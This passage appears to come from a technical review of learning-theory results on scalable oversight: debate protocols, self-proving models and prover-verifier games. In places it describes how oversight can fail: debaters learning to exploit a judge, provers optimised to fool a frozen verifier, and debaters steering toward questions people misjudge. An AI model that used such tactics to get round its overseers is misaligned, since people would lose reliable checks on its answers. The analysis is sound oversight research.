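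The experiment did not train the debaters, so it could not measure regret or how many rounds learning takes. It is also only loosely connected to the theory. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, follow-the-perturbed-leader picks each utterance with a probability that grows exponentially with its past reward. Sampling from a language model uses a similar formula, but with the model's own word scores in place of past rewards. The noise in the experiment may simply have made the debaters less repetitive. In one control transcript, both sides kept offering the same quotation from the passage, round after round, until the 500-character limit cut them off.

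### The hidden game problem

Most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ utterances are gibberish that a debater should not have to consider. Chen and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which r utterances always earn the full reward and all others earn almost nothing. In the later, more general *hidden game problem*, each player has an unknown set of r strategies that earn more than all others, whatever the opponent does.

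The algorithm for this problem builds a shortlist:

1. The player starts with a single strategy on the list.
2. In the early rounds, it asks an oracle for the best replacement for each strategy on the list, and adds the answers. The list can at most double each time.
3. It runs a standard learning algorithm on the shortlist, and follow-the-perturbed-leader on all N strategies alongside it.
4. A third algorithm learns how much weight to give each of the two, and the player uses a fixed point of the combination.

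A best replacement always belongs to the hidden set, so the shortlist never has more than r strategies. The bound is on *swap regret*, which allows a different replacement for every strategy at once and is therefore at least as large as external or internal regret. If the hidden set exists, swap regret is of order √(T r³ log r), regardless of N. External regret is still of order √(T log N) if there is no such set.

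For ε = 0.1, the swap-regret bound gives about 230,000 rounds when r = 10 and about 2.4 million when r = 20. Both exceed the 70,000 rounds for external regret with N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and zero-sum debate requires only external regret. The hidden set reduces the number of rounds only if r is at most 7 or N is far larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, as it is when N counts the settings of a neural network.

A trained language model probably would not satisfy the assumption with a small r. It already avoids gibberish, but it still has to choose among sensible arguments. An argument with 20 words that each have one good synonym has about a million versions. If r is a million, the bound is over 10²¹ rounds. A trainer could count paraphrases as one strategy, but only if the judge treats them alike.

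Specialised rebuttals are a more serious problem. An objection that a source is out of date may be the best reply to one argument and useless against another. Because it is sometimes the best reply, it has to be in the hidden set. It must then beat everything outside the set, even against arguments where it is useless, so every utterance that does better against those arguments must be in the set too. The set could easily grow to include most of what a competent debater might say.

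### Who learns the judge?

Lechner and colleagues object that the debaters in both models never have to learn how the judge rules, and that both models assume the equilibrium answer is correct. The first objection is right, because an oracle can return the best reply only if it already has information about how the judge would rule on replies nobody has tried. Learning this is the part of training that uses human judgments, and the bounds don't include it.

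The assumption about correct answers is easier to defend, because other work tries to prove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. If a protocol meets this standard, a learning algorithm only has to find an equilibrium. But it might have to find one very precisely. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the tolerance was 1/409,600. With N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula for the perturbed oracle then gives about 116 trillion rounds.

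Lechner and colleagues also prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, even when the debaters do not know the judge. Their definition of regret is stricter than external regret. It counts every round that the Responder loses, except those in which the Proposer gave the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat. External regret only compares the Responder with one fixed utterance, so if the question changes every round, a Responder can match the best fixed utterance and still miss a winning reply each time.

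## Debaters who do not know the judge: the online learning model

In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the debaters start without knowing how the judge rules and can learn this only from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues count wrong answers instead of rounds or queries. They focus on learning because they expect AI systems to be ahead of people mainly in what they have learned about the world, and less in solving computational problems that are hard for everyone.

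### The protocol

Questions arrive one at a time, and each has two possible answers, such as yes and no. Every round is one judged game:

1. A question arrives.
2. The Proposer answers yes or no.
3. The debaters take turns making a fixed number of arguments, which they choose from a finite list.
4. The judge announces which answer the debate supports. The Proposer wins if this matches its own answer.
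5. The next question arrives. Nobody ever tells the debaters the true answer to the last one.

A false answer in step 2 counts as a mistake even if the Proposer wins. The debaters see who won, but a Proposer can win with a false answer or lose with a true one.

The judge follows a fixed rule. Each question must have exactly one answer that the Proposer can successfully defend against any reply, and this answer counts as the true one. The model therefore assumes that honest arguments can win, and covers only whether the debaters will learn to make them.

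The debaters know a set of possible judges, the *verifier class*, which includes the real one. A learner's *mistake bound* is the largest number of mistakes it can make with any judge in the class and any sequence of questions, however long.

One class of judges in the paper works like a search for an error in a document. Suppose the document has eight paragraphs, and the question in every round is whether it contains an error. Each debater points to one paragraph. The judge says yes if either paragraph contains the error, and no otherwise. The class has nine possible judges, one for each paragraph that could contain the error and one for a document with no error.

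If the debaters cooperate, they can check two paragraphs per round and finish after four rounds. Until then they have to answer without knowing. If they alternate between yes and no, at most two of the four answers are wrong and all later answers are right, so their mistake bound is two.

### A tree of everything that could happen

To find the best possible mistake bound for a class, Lechner and colleagues treat the cooperating debaters as one learner and draw the possible runs as a tree. Each node contains a question and has one branch for each move the learner could make, where a move is an answer together with a complete debate. The node at the end of a branch contains the resulting verdict and the next question.

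A tree is thus a plan for making the learner fail, with a response to everything the learner might do. The only restriction is that the verdicts along each path must fit at least one judge in the class.

To score a path, count how many of its answers would be wrong under each judge that still fits the verdicts, and take the largest count. The learner chooses the path, so a tree guarantees only the lowest score of any of its paths, which is called its depth. The *debate learning dimension* is the greatest depth of any tree:

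DLdim = max over trees, min over paths, max over fitting judges of (wrong answers on the path)

In the document example, under a good plan, the verdict is "no" in the first three rounds. At least two paragraphs are then unchecked, so both answers are still possible in round four. The learner's first four answers must include at least two yeses or at least two noes, and the plan can make that pair wrong. The dimension is therefore at least two, and the alternating strategy shows it is at most two.

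The count must include past mistakes because the learner doesn't know how many it has made. Suppose it answered yes, no and yes, and every verdict was "no". The next debate will check the last two paragraphs and settle the matter.

| Next answer | Total mistakes if there is no error | Total mistakes if there is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 1 |
| No | 2 | 2 |

"No" is better in the worst case, but the learner can determine this only if it keeps a separate count of past mistakes for each possibility. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after every round, so the number of past mistakes is the same under every remaining possibility and doesn't affect the next choice.

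Lechner and colleagues prove that the debate learning dimension is exactly the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve. The deepest tree shows that no such learner can do better. A learner can match the bound by calculating, for each possible move, the largest total of past and future mistakes it could end up with, and picking the move with the smallest total. This worst-case total starts no higher than the dimension and never rises during the run.

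If the questions are independent draws from one source, a small dimension limits the number of judged games needed to reach a given expected error rate. Without independence, the mistakes can come late. To get this guarantee, the trainer runs the learner for T rounds, picks one of the rounds at random, and deploys the learner as it was at the start of that round. The expected number of mistakes over the T rounds is at most the dimension d, so the deployed learner's expected error rate is at most d/T. With d = 10, 200 judged games are enough for an expected error rate of at most 5 percent. That is fewer than the 738 games needed to measure a win rate to within five points.

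The number is so low because verdicts always follow the judge's rule, the debaters know a class that contains the real judge, and the learner can search an enormous tree before every move. Lechner and colleagues work out the dimension only for very simple classes, and nobody knows its value for a realistic class of human judges.

### How regret limits mistakes

A short proof shows that, when the debaters compete, the earlier bound still limits their wrong answers to the sum of their regrets.

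Suppose that in T rounds the Proposer loses L_P times and the Responder loses L_R times. One of them loses each round, so L_P + L_R = T. Let U be the number of *irrefutable* rounds, in which the Proposer defends the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat. Even a Responder that knew the judge would lose these, so its regret is L_R − U. A Proposer that knew the judge would never lose, so its regret is L_P. Mistakes can happen only in the other T − U rounds, and therefore

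mistakes ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_R − U)

For example, if the Proposer loses 12 of 100 rounds and 80 of its 88 wins are irrefutable, the debaters' regrets are 12 and 8, so at most 20 answers are wrong. The bound holds for every run, even if the debaters are far from equilibrium. But a developer can't use it to monitor training, because only someone who knew the judge's rule could tell which wins were irrefutable.

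### Four possible judges

Lechner and colleagues argue from this bound that debaters should minimise regret instead of losses. If the Proposer plays irrefutably in every round, the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every Responder strategy therefore has the same worst-case loss, so even useless strategies are optimal by that measure.

The example has one question, such as whether a bridge is safe. The Proposer answers yes or no and cites one of two documents, and the Responder then says yes or no. One document is decisive. If the Proposer cites it, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the Responder says. Otherwise, the judge adopts the Responder's answer. Either answer could be right and either document could be decisive, so there are four possible judges.

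The Proposer picks one of the four combinations of answer and document at random. It keeps using that combination while it wins, and after a loss it crosses the combination out and picks another at random. The result depends on whether the Responder always agrees or always disagrees with the Proposer's answer:

| Proposer's combination | Responder agrees | Responder disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive document | Wins from then on | Wins from then on |
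| Right answer, other document | Wins from then on | Loses once, no mistake |
| Wrong answer, decisive document | Loses once, one mistake | Loses once, one mistake |
| Wrong answer, other document | Wins from then on, always wrong | Loses once, one mistake |

Against the agreeing Responder, the Proposer starts with the last combination a quarter of the time and then gives the wrong answer forever. This alone makes the expected number of mistakes at least T/4, which is the bound in the paper. The Proposer can also start with the third combination, lose, and then pick the fourth with probability one third. The exact expectation is

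T/4 + (1/4)·(1 + (T − 1)/3) = T/3 + 1/6

which is 33.5 mistakes in 100 rounds.

The disagreeing Responder has no regret, because it wins every round that anyone could win. The Proposer then tries combinations until it finds the first one in the table. Each of the other three is equally likely to come before or after it, so the Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues use this average as their bound on mistakes, but one of the three losing combinations contains the right answer, so the expected number is exactly 1.

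The example shows that worst-case loss is a poor way to define a good Responder, but not that rewarding a Responder for winning would produce a bad one. The agreeing Responder loses rounds it could have won, and if it tried disagreeing, ordinary training would reward it for doing so. Once the Proposer has chosen its arguments, the Responder's reply cannot change whether the round is irrefutable, so any reply that wins the round also avoids regret.

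### Does competition prevent learning?

In another example, Lechner and colleagues find that competing debaters can fail even if they minimise worst-case regret. One special question may come up repeatedly, and the judge answers it correctly whatever the debaters argue. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, and the right answer to all of them is no. For each ordinary question, one of two arguments is strong, and the debaters cannot know which until they have debated that question. If the Proposer uses the strong argument, the verdict is no. Otherwise the judge adopts the Responder's answer.

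Cooperating debaters answer no to all ordinary questions. On the special question they guess once and then repeat the verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

A competing Proposer picks the weak argument on half of all new ordinary questions and loses those rounds. If every question is new, no Proposer can average fewer than T/2 losses, so T/2 is the lowest possible worst-case regret. Lechner and colleagues then consider a Proposer that flips a coin whenever the special question comes up. Even if every round uses the special question, it loses only T/2 rounds on average, which is no more than the lowest possible worst-case regret. Its strategy therefore counts as optimal, although half its answers are wrong.

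This failure depends entirely on which strategy the Proposer uses among those with equally good worst-case regret. The Proposer could instead remember the first verdict on the special question and repeat it. Its worst-case regret would still be T/2, since memory doesn't help with new ordinary questions, but it would make at most one mistake on any sequence of questions, as the cooperating debaters do.

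The theorem therefore doesn't justify the paper's claim that in some cases competing debaters cannot learn but cooperating ones can. It shows that worst-case regret fails to distinguish good strategies from bad ones, the same weakness Lechner and colleagues find in worst-case loss. A training method that reinforces winning answers would soon stop the Proposer from flipping coins on a question whose verdict never changes.

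Competition slows the search for the error in the document example, which the paper analyses only for cooperating debaters. Suppose the error is in paragraph 8. A Proposer that wants to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case answers "no error" until someone finds one, because this way it loses at most once. If it answered "error" in the first round, it could lose for pointing to the wrong paragraph and lose again after switching to "no error". It also has no reason to help with the search, so it points to paragraph 1 every time. The Responder starts with paragraph 2, checks one new paragraph per round and finds the error in round seven.

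By then the Proposer has given seven wrong answers, compared with at most two for cooperating debaters. It has lost one round, and the Responder has lost six that it could have won by pointing to paragraph 8. The two regrets add up to seven, so the regret bound is exact here. Even if the Proposer also pointed to a new paragraph each time, four answers could be wrong. So competition slows the search in this example, but it doesn't stop the debaters from learning.

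### Rewarding cooperation

Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters is promising and underexplored. Their debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, but the protocol never reveals mistakes, so a trainer can't reward the debaters for avoiding them.

The trainer could instead reward both debaters whenever the verdict matches the Proposer's answer. In the bridge example, the debaters would earn the full reward in every round by agreeing on the wrong answer and citing the document that isn't decisive. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, because it rewards the Responder for disagreeing. The debate learning dimension describes what a learner could achieve if its goal were already the right answer. Finding a reward that produces such a learner is a separate problem.

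*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes rewarding each debater for how much its messages reveal about the right answer, and argues that under its conditions this is provably better than competition. A trainer would need to know the right answers to calculate that reward. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. It reports better results than adversarial debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models. Those results measure how well the judge decides, so they don't show how many verdicts it takes to train the debaters.

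### When some verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues also allow up to k wrong verdicts, meaning verdicts that differ from what the judge's own rule would give. They study this only for cooperating debaters.

The document example shows how a few wrong verdicts can multiply the debaters' mistakes. With 4d paragraphs, the dimension is d. Suppose the judge overlooks the error the first k times someone points to it. The debaters then have to check every paragraph k + 1 times before they can be sure, which takes 2d(k + 1) rounds at two paragraphs per round. If they alternate between yes and no in the meantime, d(k + 1) of their answers may be wrong. With eight paragraphs and k = 5, they can make 12 mistakes, compared with two if the judge never overlooks the error.

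The paper proves that any learner, even a randomised one, can be forced to make on the order of kd mistakes in this example. The proof gives a figure of about kd, which is too high by a factor of two because it treats "error" and "no error" as equally likely after any run of "no" verdicts, when each "no" makes an error less likely. Against the proof's random choice of judges, a learner that answers no until the judge says yes makes only about kd/2 mistakes on average. The correction doesn't change the order of growth.

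The wrong verdicts in this example fall on exactly the debates that would have settled the question. For d = 10, about one wrong verdict in 20 is enough. Errors that fall at random can do much less harm. In another of the paper's examples, all questions have the same answer, but the debaters don't know whether it is yes or no. Each question allows four possible debates, one of which misleads the judge. The debaters argue at random, so each verdict is right with probability 3/4, and they always answer with the majority of past verdicts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority after s rounds is wrong with probability at most exp(−s/8). The sum of this bound over all rounds is below 9, so the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run.

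Now suppose a random third of the verdicts are corrupted, meaning they always give the wrong answer. The chance of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, so the verdicts contain no information. The debaters are wrong half the time, which is 1.5 mistakes for every corrupted verdict. But if a fifth of the verdicts are corrupted, 60 percent of all verdicts are right. By the same calculation, the expected number of mistakes is then at most about 51, even in 10,000 rounds with 2,000 corrupted verdicts.

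### A vote among learners

For any class of dimension d, Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average:

1. Start 4k copies of the best learner for error-free verdicts.
2. For each question, give the answer that most copies propose.
3. Pick one copy at random and hold the debate it suggests.
4. Show the verdict only to that copy.

Each wrong verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3k copies never receive one. A copy that has received only correct verdicts makes at most d mistakes in the rounds for which it was picked. All 4k copies together therefore make at most 4kd such mistakes.

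When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of them have seen only correct verdicts. A copy picked at random is one of these with probability at least 1/4. On average, then, at least one of the 4kd possible mistakes occurs for every four mistakes by the majority, so the majority makes at most 16kd mistakes. The trainer has to know k, or an upper limit on it, before training starts.

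Learners that can see their mistakes can use a simpler method. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that justifies each answer with an earlier example. For instance, it might call an animal a zebra because the animal resembles a zebra in an earlier picture. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that separates the new animal from the earlier example, such as its lack of stripes. After d + 1 mistakes, the learner knows that some feedback was wrong and starts again. In debate, the learner doesn't know when it has made a mistake, so it can't tell when to restart.

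In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after every question, except on k questions where the answer shown is wrong. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best randomised learner makes k + Θ(√(kd) + d) mistakes in this setting. The d in this formula is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of the debate learning dimension. The table sets the formula's unknown constant to 1.

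| Feedback | Mistakes with k wrong responses | k = 1,000 and d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer every round | k + √(kd) + d | 1,110 |
| Answer and distinguishing feature after each mistake | at most (k + 1)d + k | 11,010 |
| Debate verdict, for any class | at most 16kd | 160,000 |
| Debate verdict, in the document example | at least about kd/2 | 5,000 |

In ordinary online learning, the error rate approaches the share of wrong labels over a long run. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the learner ends up wrong about 5 percent of the time. Debate has no such general guarantee, and hidden answers are only part of the reason. Bar Oz and colleagues prove a lower bound of (k + 1)d − k − 2 even for learners that see their mistakes. In their hardest class, d pieces of feedback about the same earlier example reveal the answer but d − 1 reveal nothing, so a single wrong label can waste about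 d rounds.

### Error rates of real judges

If a share η of all verdicts is wrong, the 16kd bound allows an error rate of up to 16ηd. This is better than guessing only if η is below 1/(32d), which is about 3 percent for d = 1 and 0.3 percent for d = 10.

Measured error rates are much higher. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. With a weighted vote among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When GPT-5.2 judged the debates, it was right 90.4 percent of the time afterward. Even with that error rate of 9.6 percent, the bound for d = 1 allows about 1.5 mistakes per question.

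Some of these errors may not be wrong verdicts under the model's definition. A judge who follows a sound rule can still side with the wrong answer if the honest debater misses the best argument, and better training would make such errors less common. Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters, so their results don't separate the two kinds of error. But training could also make wrong verdicts more common if the debaters learn to exploit the judge.

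### Letting the Responder choose the errors

Another approach is to change the debate so that its result can survive some errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The Responder gets two new powers:

- It chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions from an agreed distribution.
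- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, the Responder may replace the person's answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the Proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such set of errors. The errors fall where they do the most damage, as in the worst case of the online model. But a learner in that model has to answer every question, while Irving's game can leave a question undecided. In the document example, if the Responder can mark any single paragraph, a Proposer can prove neither "error" nor "no error", because changing one judgment is enough to overturn either.

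A rule for every possible question is too large to write down. Irving therefore suggests freezing a copy of the Responder before the debate and asking the copy whether to mark each question as it comes up. The protocol tests the copy on sampled questions to check that it doesn't mark too many, which takes no human judgments. The frozen copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

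It is an open problem which distribution of questions to use when measuring errors. Chen and colleagues measure errors in their single-prover protocol on the questions in one particular computation. Irving considers two other distributions, the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters ask. If people misjudge 1 percent of the questions they normally receive, trained debaters could still steer almost every debate into that 1 percent. Measuring errors on the debaters' own questions avoids this problem, and a developer can observe those questions in the debaters' games. But a low error rate on them is still an assumption, and they may be very unlike the questions people usually judge.

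In a comment on the post, Wei Dai points out that the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions. The Responder could then mark all of them, and the Proposer would lose unless it could prove its claim without any human answers. Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. Irving replies that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Alternatively, he suggests raising ε until the debaters stop making useful progress and then lowering it slightly. This gives the largest ε that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

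## Self-proving models: one prover trained against a fixed verifier

For some questions, people can write a computer program that checks a proof of the answer and almost never accepts a wrong one. The Responder is then unnecessary, because the program finds the flaws itself. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, study how to train a single model, the prover, to pass such a check. (The 2025 conference version has a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.)

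A self-proving model gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. In the paper's example, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the prover answers 53 and gives the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks two things:

1. 53 divides both 212 and 159.
2. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 equals 53.

No wrong answer can pass both checks. For example, the answer 1 passes the first, but any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no proof can pass the second.

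Other proof systems take several rounds, in which the verifier queries the prover. Completeness and soundness both hold for every question. The completeness level is always 1. The soundness level, s, applies even to a prover with unlimited computing power that knows the verifier's code. In the divisor example, s is zero.

A model's *verifiability* is only an average, the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a random question from a given source. A model with verifiability β is right on at least a fraction β − s of those questions. The 738 games from the first section, which measure a win rate to within five points, therefore also give a lower bound on how often the model is right, without an answer key or human judgments.

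### Two ways to train the prover

Transcript learning trains the model on recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted, making it more likely to produce the same answers and proofs. If an efficient honest prover exists, the trainer can run it to produce them. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to work backwards. For example, factoring p − 1 for a given large prime p is hard, but a trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to how the examples were generated instead of a general skill.

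Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no recorded proofs. The model answers a question, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The algorithm makes everything the model wrote more likely after an acceptance and changes nothing after a rejection.

### The theorem for transcript learning

The convergence theorem concerns the *agreement* A, the probability that the model reproduces the recorded proof token by token (a token is a word, digit or other unit of text). Agreement is never higher than verifiability, because the verifier accepts every recorded proof. The theorem makes four assumptions:

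- **Concavity.** As a function of the model's parameters, A has no separate peaks or valleys where training could get stuck.
- **An achievable good model.** Some setting of the parameters, at a distance of at most B from zero, has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- **Bounded gradients.** A small change in the parameters changes the logarithm of any token's probability by at most L times the size of the change.
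- **Short proofs.** The exchange contains at most C tokens.

Transcript learning then produces a model with an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after

N = 4C²B²L² / ε²

recorded proofs, with one update per proof. For C = 10, B = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is four million. Halving the length of the proofs reduces the number by a factor of four.

The proof treats training as gradient ascent on A. Each update points in the right direction on average and has length at most CL before scaling by the learning rate. By a standard theorem, the value of A at the average of the parameters over all N updates is at most CBL/√N below its value at the best setting. Setting this bound equal to ε/2 gives the formula.

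The second assumption is stricter than it looks. The numbers −2 and 3 also prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. If each pair appeared in half of the recorded proofs, no model could have an agreement above one half, even if the verifier accepted all its answers.

Concavity is the least realistic assumption. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for neural networks in general. If it must hold over all parameter values, it fails for every model that can improve at all. A concave function that slopes down in some direction keeps falling at least as steeply, so it would eventually drop below zero, and a probability cannot. Requiring concavity only within distance B of the origin, and moving the parameters back whenever an update takes them outside, would repair the theorem.

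Even then, concavity implies that the starting model is fairly good. The slope of A at the start is at most CL times the starting agreement, and a concave function never rises above its tangent, so the starting agreement must be at least (1 − ε/2)/(1 + CBL), or about 0.9 percent in the example. But the algorithm starts with all parameters at zero, where an ordinary network gives every token the same probability. With 210 possible tokens and nine tokens to reproduce, the starting agreement is about 10⁻²¹. CBL must be so large to allow this that the formula gives a requirement of more than 10⁴⁴ recorded proofs. The theorem shows how proof length matters in well-behaved cases, but it doesn't predict how much data a real network needs.

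### Learning from verdicts alone

Amit and colleagues prove only that each update in reinforcement learning from verifier feedback points, on average, in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. They leave convergence to future work, so they do not state how many verdicts this method needs.

The method needs a starting model whose attempts the verifier sometimes accepts, because only accepted attempts update the model. If the verifier accepts one attempt in a million, the first update takes a million attempts on average. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning and switching to learning from verdicts once the verifier accepts some of the model's attempts.

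*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for a related method, which rewards a model for producing the right response. On questions where the starting model does so with probability α, and a margin γ separates right responses from wrong ones, the method reaches an expected error of ε after about 1/(αγ²ε) iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this is 4,000 iterations for α = 0.01 and 40 million for α = 0.000001. The average error over all questions is harder to reduce, because the starting model may have almost no chance of answering some of them correctly. The paper proves that reducing it below what ordinary pre-training achieves can take exponentially many verdicts. If each step of a response is rewarded, the number needed grows only linearly with the response's length.

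### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, using pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Transcript learning took 100,000 updates of 1,024 examples each, drawn from about ten million sequences. They tested the model on 1,000 new pairs. In a third condition, annotated transcript learning, the training data also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the proof.

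| Training | Right answers | Right and proved | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript learning, then verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Proving an answer was much harder for the model than finding it. Training on the intermediate steps helped most. The model did more than copy these steps, since it also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than any example in the training data.

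Learning from verdicts was very slow. Training started from a model with a verifiability of 40 or 48 percent (the paper gives both figures) and took four million iterations, which ran for over a month on one graphics processor. At the stated 2,048 attempts per iteration, the verifier gave about eight billion verdicts, more than human judges could give.

The experiment is small and now mainly of historical interest. By October 2026, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) had described training on automatically checked outcomes as the dominant method for improving language models after pre-training. Training directly on program verifiers, which check that code meets a formal specification, is newer and less common.

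### What a sound verifier guarantees

Soundness holds for every prover, so it does not depend on how training went. The model with 60.3 percent verifiability failed to prove 39.7 percent of its answers. This consisted of 1.2 percent that were wrong, all of which the verifier rejected, and 38.5 percent that were right but that a careful user would have had to discard. Failed training therefore makes the model less useful, but it does not lead the user to trust wrong answers. In the debate models of earlier sections, a badly trained Responder can let a false answer win.

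This protection is weaker when s is above zero and the user generates a new answer after each rejection, as Amit and colleagues suggest. If s is 1 percent, a model that is always wrong could have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one of 100 attempts past the verifier. Running the check twice on each attempt, with fresh randomness, lowers s to 0.01 percent and that chance to about 1 percent.

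The guarantee also covers only the claim the verifier checks. If a program's specification leaves out an important requirement, a harmful program can still satisfy the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore adds an audit of the submitted program that can overrule the verifier.

Finally, somebody has to write the verifier and prove it sound. As Chen and colleagues point out, self-proving models are for computations that already have a proof system with such a verifier. Nobody has one for deciding whether a study has a clear flaw.

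### Which side should commit first

If nobody can write the verifier, a neural network might learn to verify. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a verifier and a prover together on yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward for getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer is no. To reward the verifier, the trainer needs to know the correct answers.

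The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first and whether the question is known by then. Anil and colleagues compare eight possible orders, which fall into four groups. The last column covers a toy task in which the prover sees one bit and sends one message.

| Order | Do equilibria give reliable checking? | Does gradient descent find it in the toy task? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before the question is known | Yes, always | Yes, from nearby starting points |
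| Both commit at once, before the question is known | Sometimes | Yes |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then the question appears | No | No |
| The question is known before the verifier commits | No | No |

In the last group, the verifier picks the right answer to that one question and learns nothing about checking proofs. When both players choose their strategies at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

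A prover that commits first does best by sending the same message every time. If its messages were informative, the verifier would learn to reject false claims with certainty, and under the paper's logarithmic loss the prover's penalty would grow without limit. An uninformative message avoids this penalty by leaving the verifier guessing. This failure depends on the choice of loss. If half the right answers were yes and the prover earned a point for every yes from the verifier, it would score 50 percent whether or not its messages were informative.

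The debate models in earlier sections avoid this problem because their judge's rule is fixed before either debater commits to a strategy.

The first column of results covers only equilibria. The theorem for simultaneous play in the toy task is about learning, but it doesn't give the number of updates needed, and its proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

Anil and colleagues also ran a visual test in which the verifier saw only part of an image and had to decide whether a small plus sign was blue. The prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. Of the images the verifier then called blue, 99 percent were blue. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored zero on the same test. But the 99 percent result comes from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and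 the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so the experiment shows that training can produce a robust verifier but not how reliably it does so.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) later trained language models with the verifier as leader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the problem-solving model fixed and trains another to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier can check them. Its guarantee also applies only to equilibria.

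### Neural interactive proofs

The 2021 theorems assume that some verifier never accepts a false claim, but interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the match between equilibria and valid protocols no longer holds once such errors are possible. They count a protocol as valid if its worst error rate on true claims and its worst error rate on false claims add up to less than 1.

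Their four-question counterexample shows that a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. They also use it to argue that an equilibrium need not be valid, but the example as printed doesn't show this, because the prover could do better by switching to another of its listed strategies. The conclusion still makes sense, because validity has to hold for every question and a verifier that minimises its average loss can neglect a few rare ones.

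Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let the verifier ask questions over several rounds and train it on its worst-case errors instead of its average error. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The approximation is loose, because if the best protocol has a combined error of 0.1, the theorem allows the verifier to do up to 0.9 worse than that, which is just enough to include every valid protocol.

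This theorem, too, is about equilibria. Training has to overcome two further problems:

- **Worst-case errors are hard to see in a sample.** A question that comes up once in a million draws will probably be missing from a training set of 10,000. About three million draws are needed to include it with 95 percent probability. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a finite sample is enough if the worst error in the sample reliably reflects the worst error overall, and if training on the average nearly minimises the worst error in the sample. They give no general sample size, and these conditions assume away most of the difficulty.
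- **The equilibrium is hard to find.** With a prover that learns much faster than the verifier, known gradient methods converge to an equilibrium if they start close enough to one. This is a guarantee about learning, but only a local one.

In the larger experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its description or contained a subtle planted bug. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, the new protocol improved accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. The fine-tuning did not use the methods from the theory, so the experiment doesn't test the convergence results.

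Hammond and Adam-Day call for results on how the amount of data affects a weak verifier's ability to check a stronger model. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies part of this problem, the number of examples needed to learn a verifier that, on most questions, accepts no false reasoning.

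## Learned verifiers: from checked arguments to unseen questions

Learning theory has a standard way to calculate how many training questions are enough for results to carry over to new ones. It assumes that each debater chooses from a finite list of strategies.

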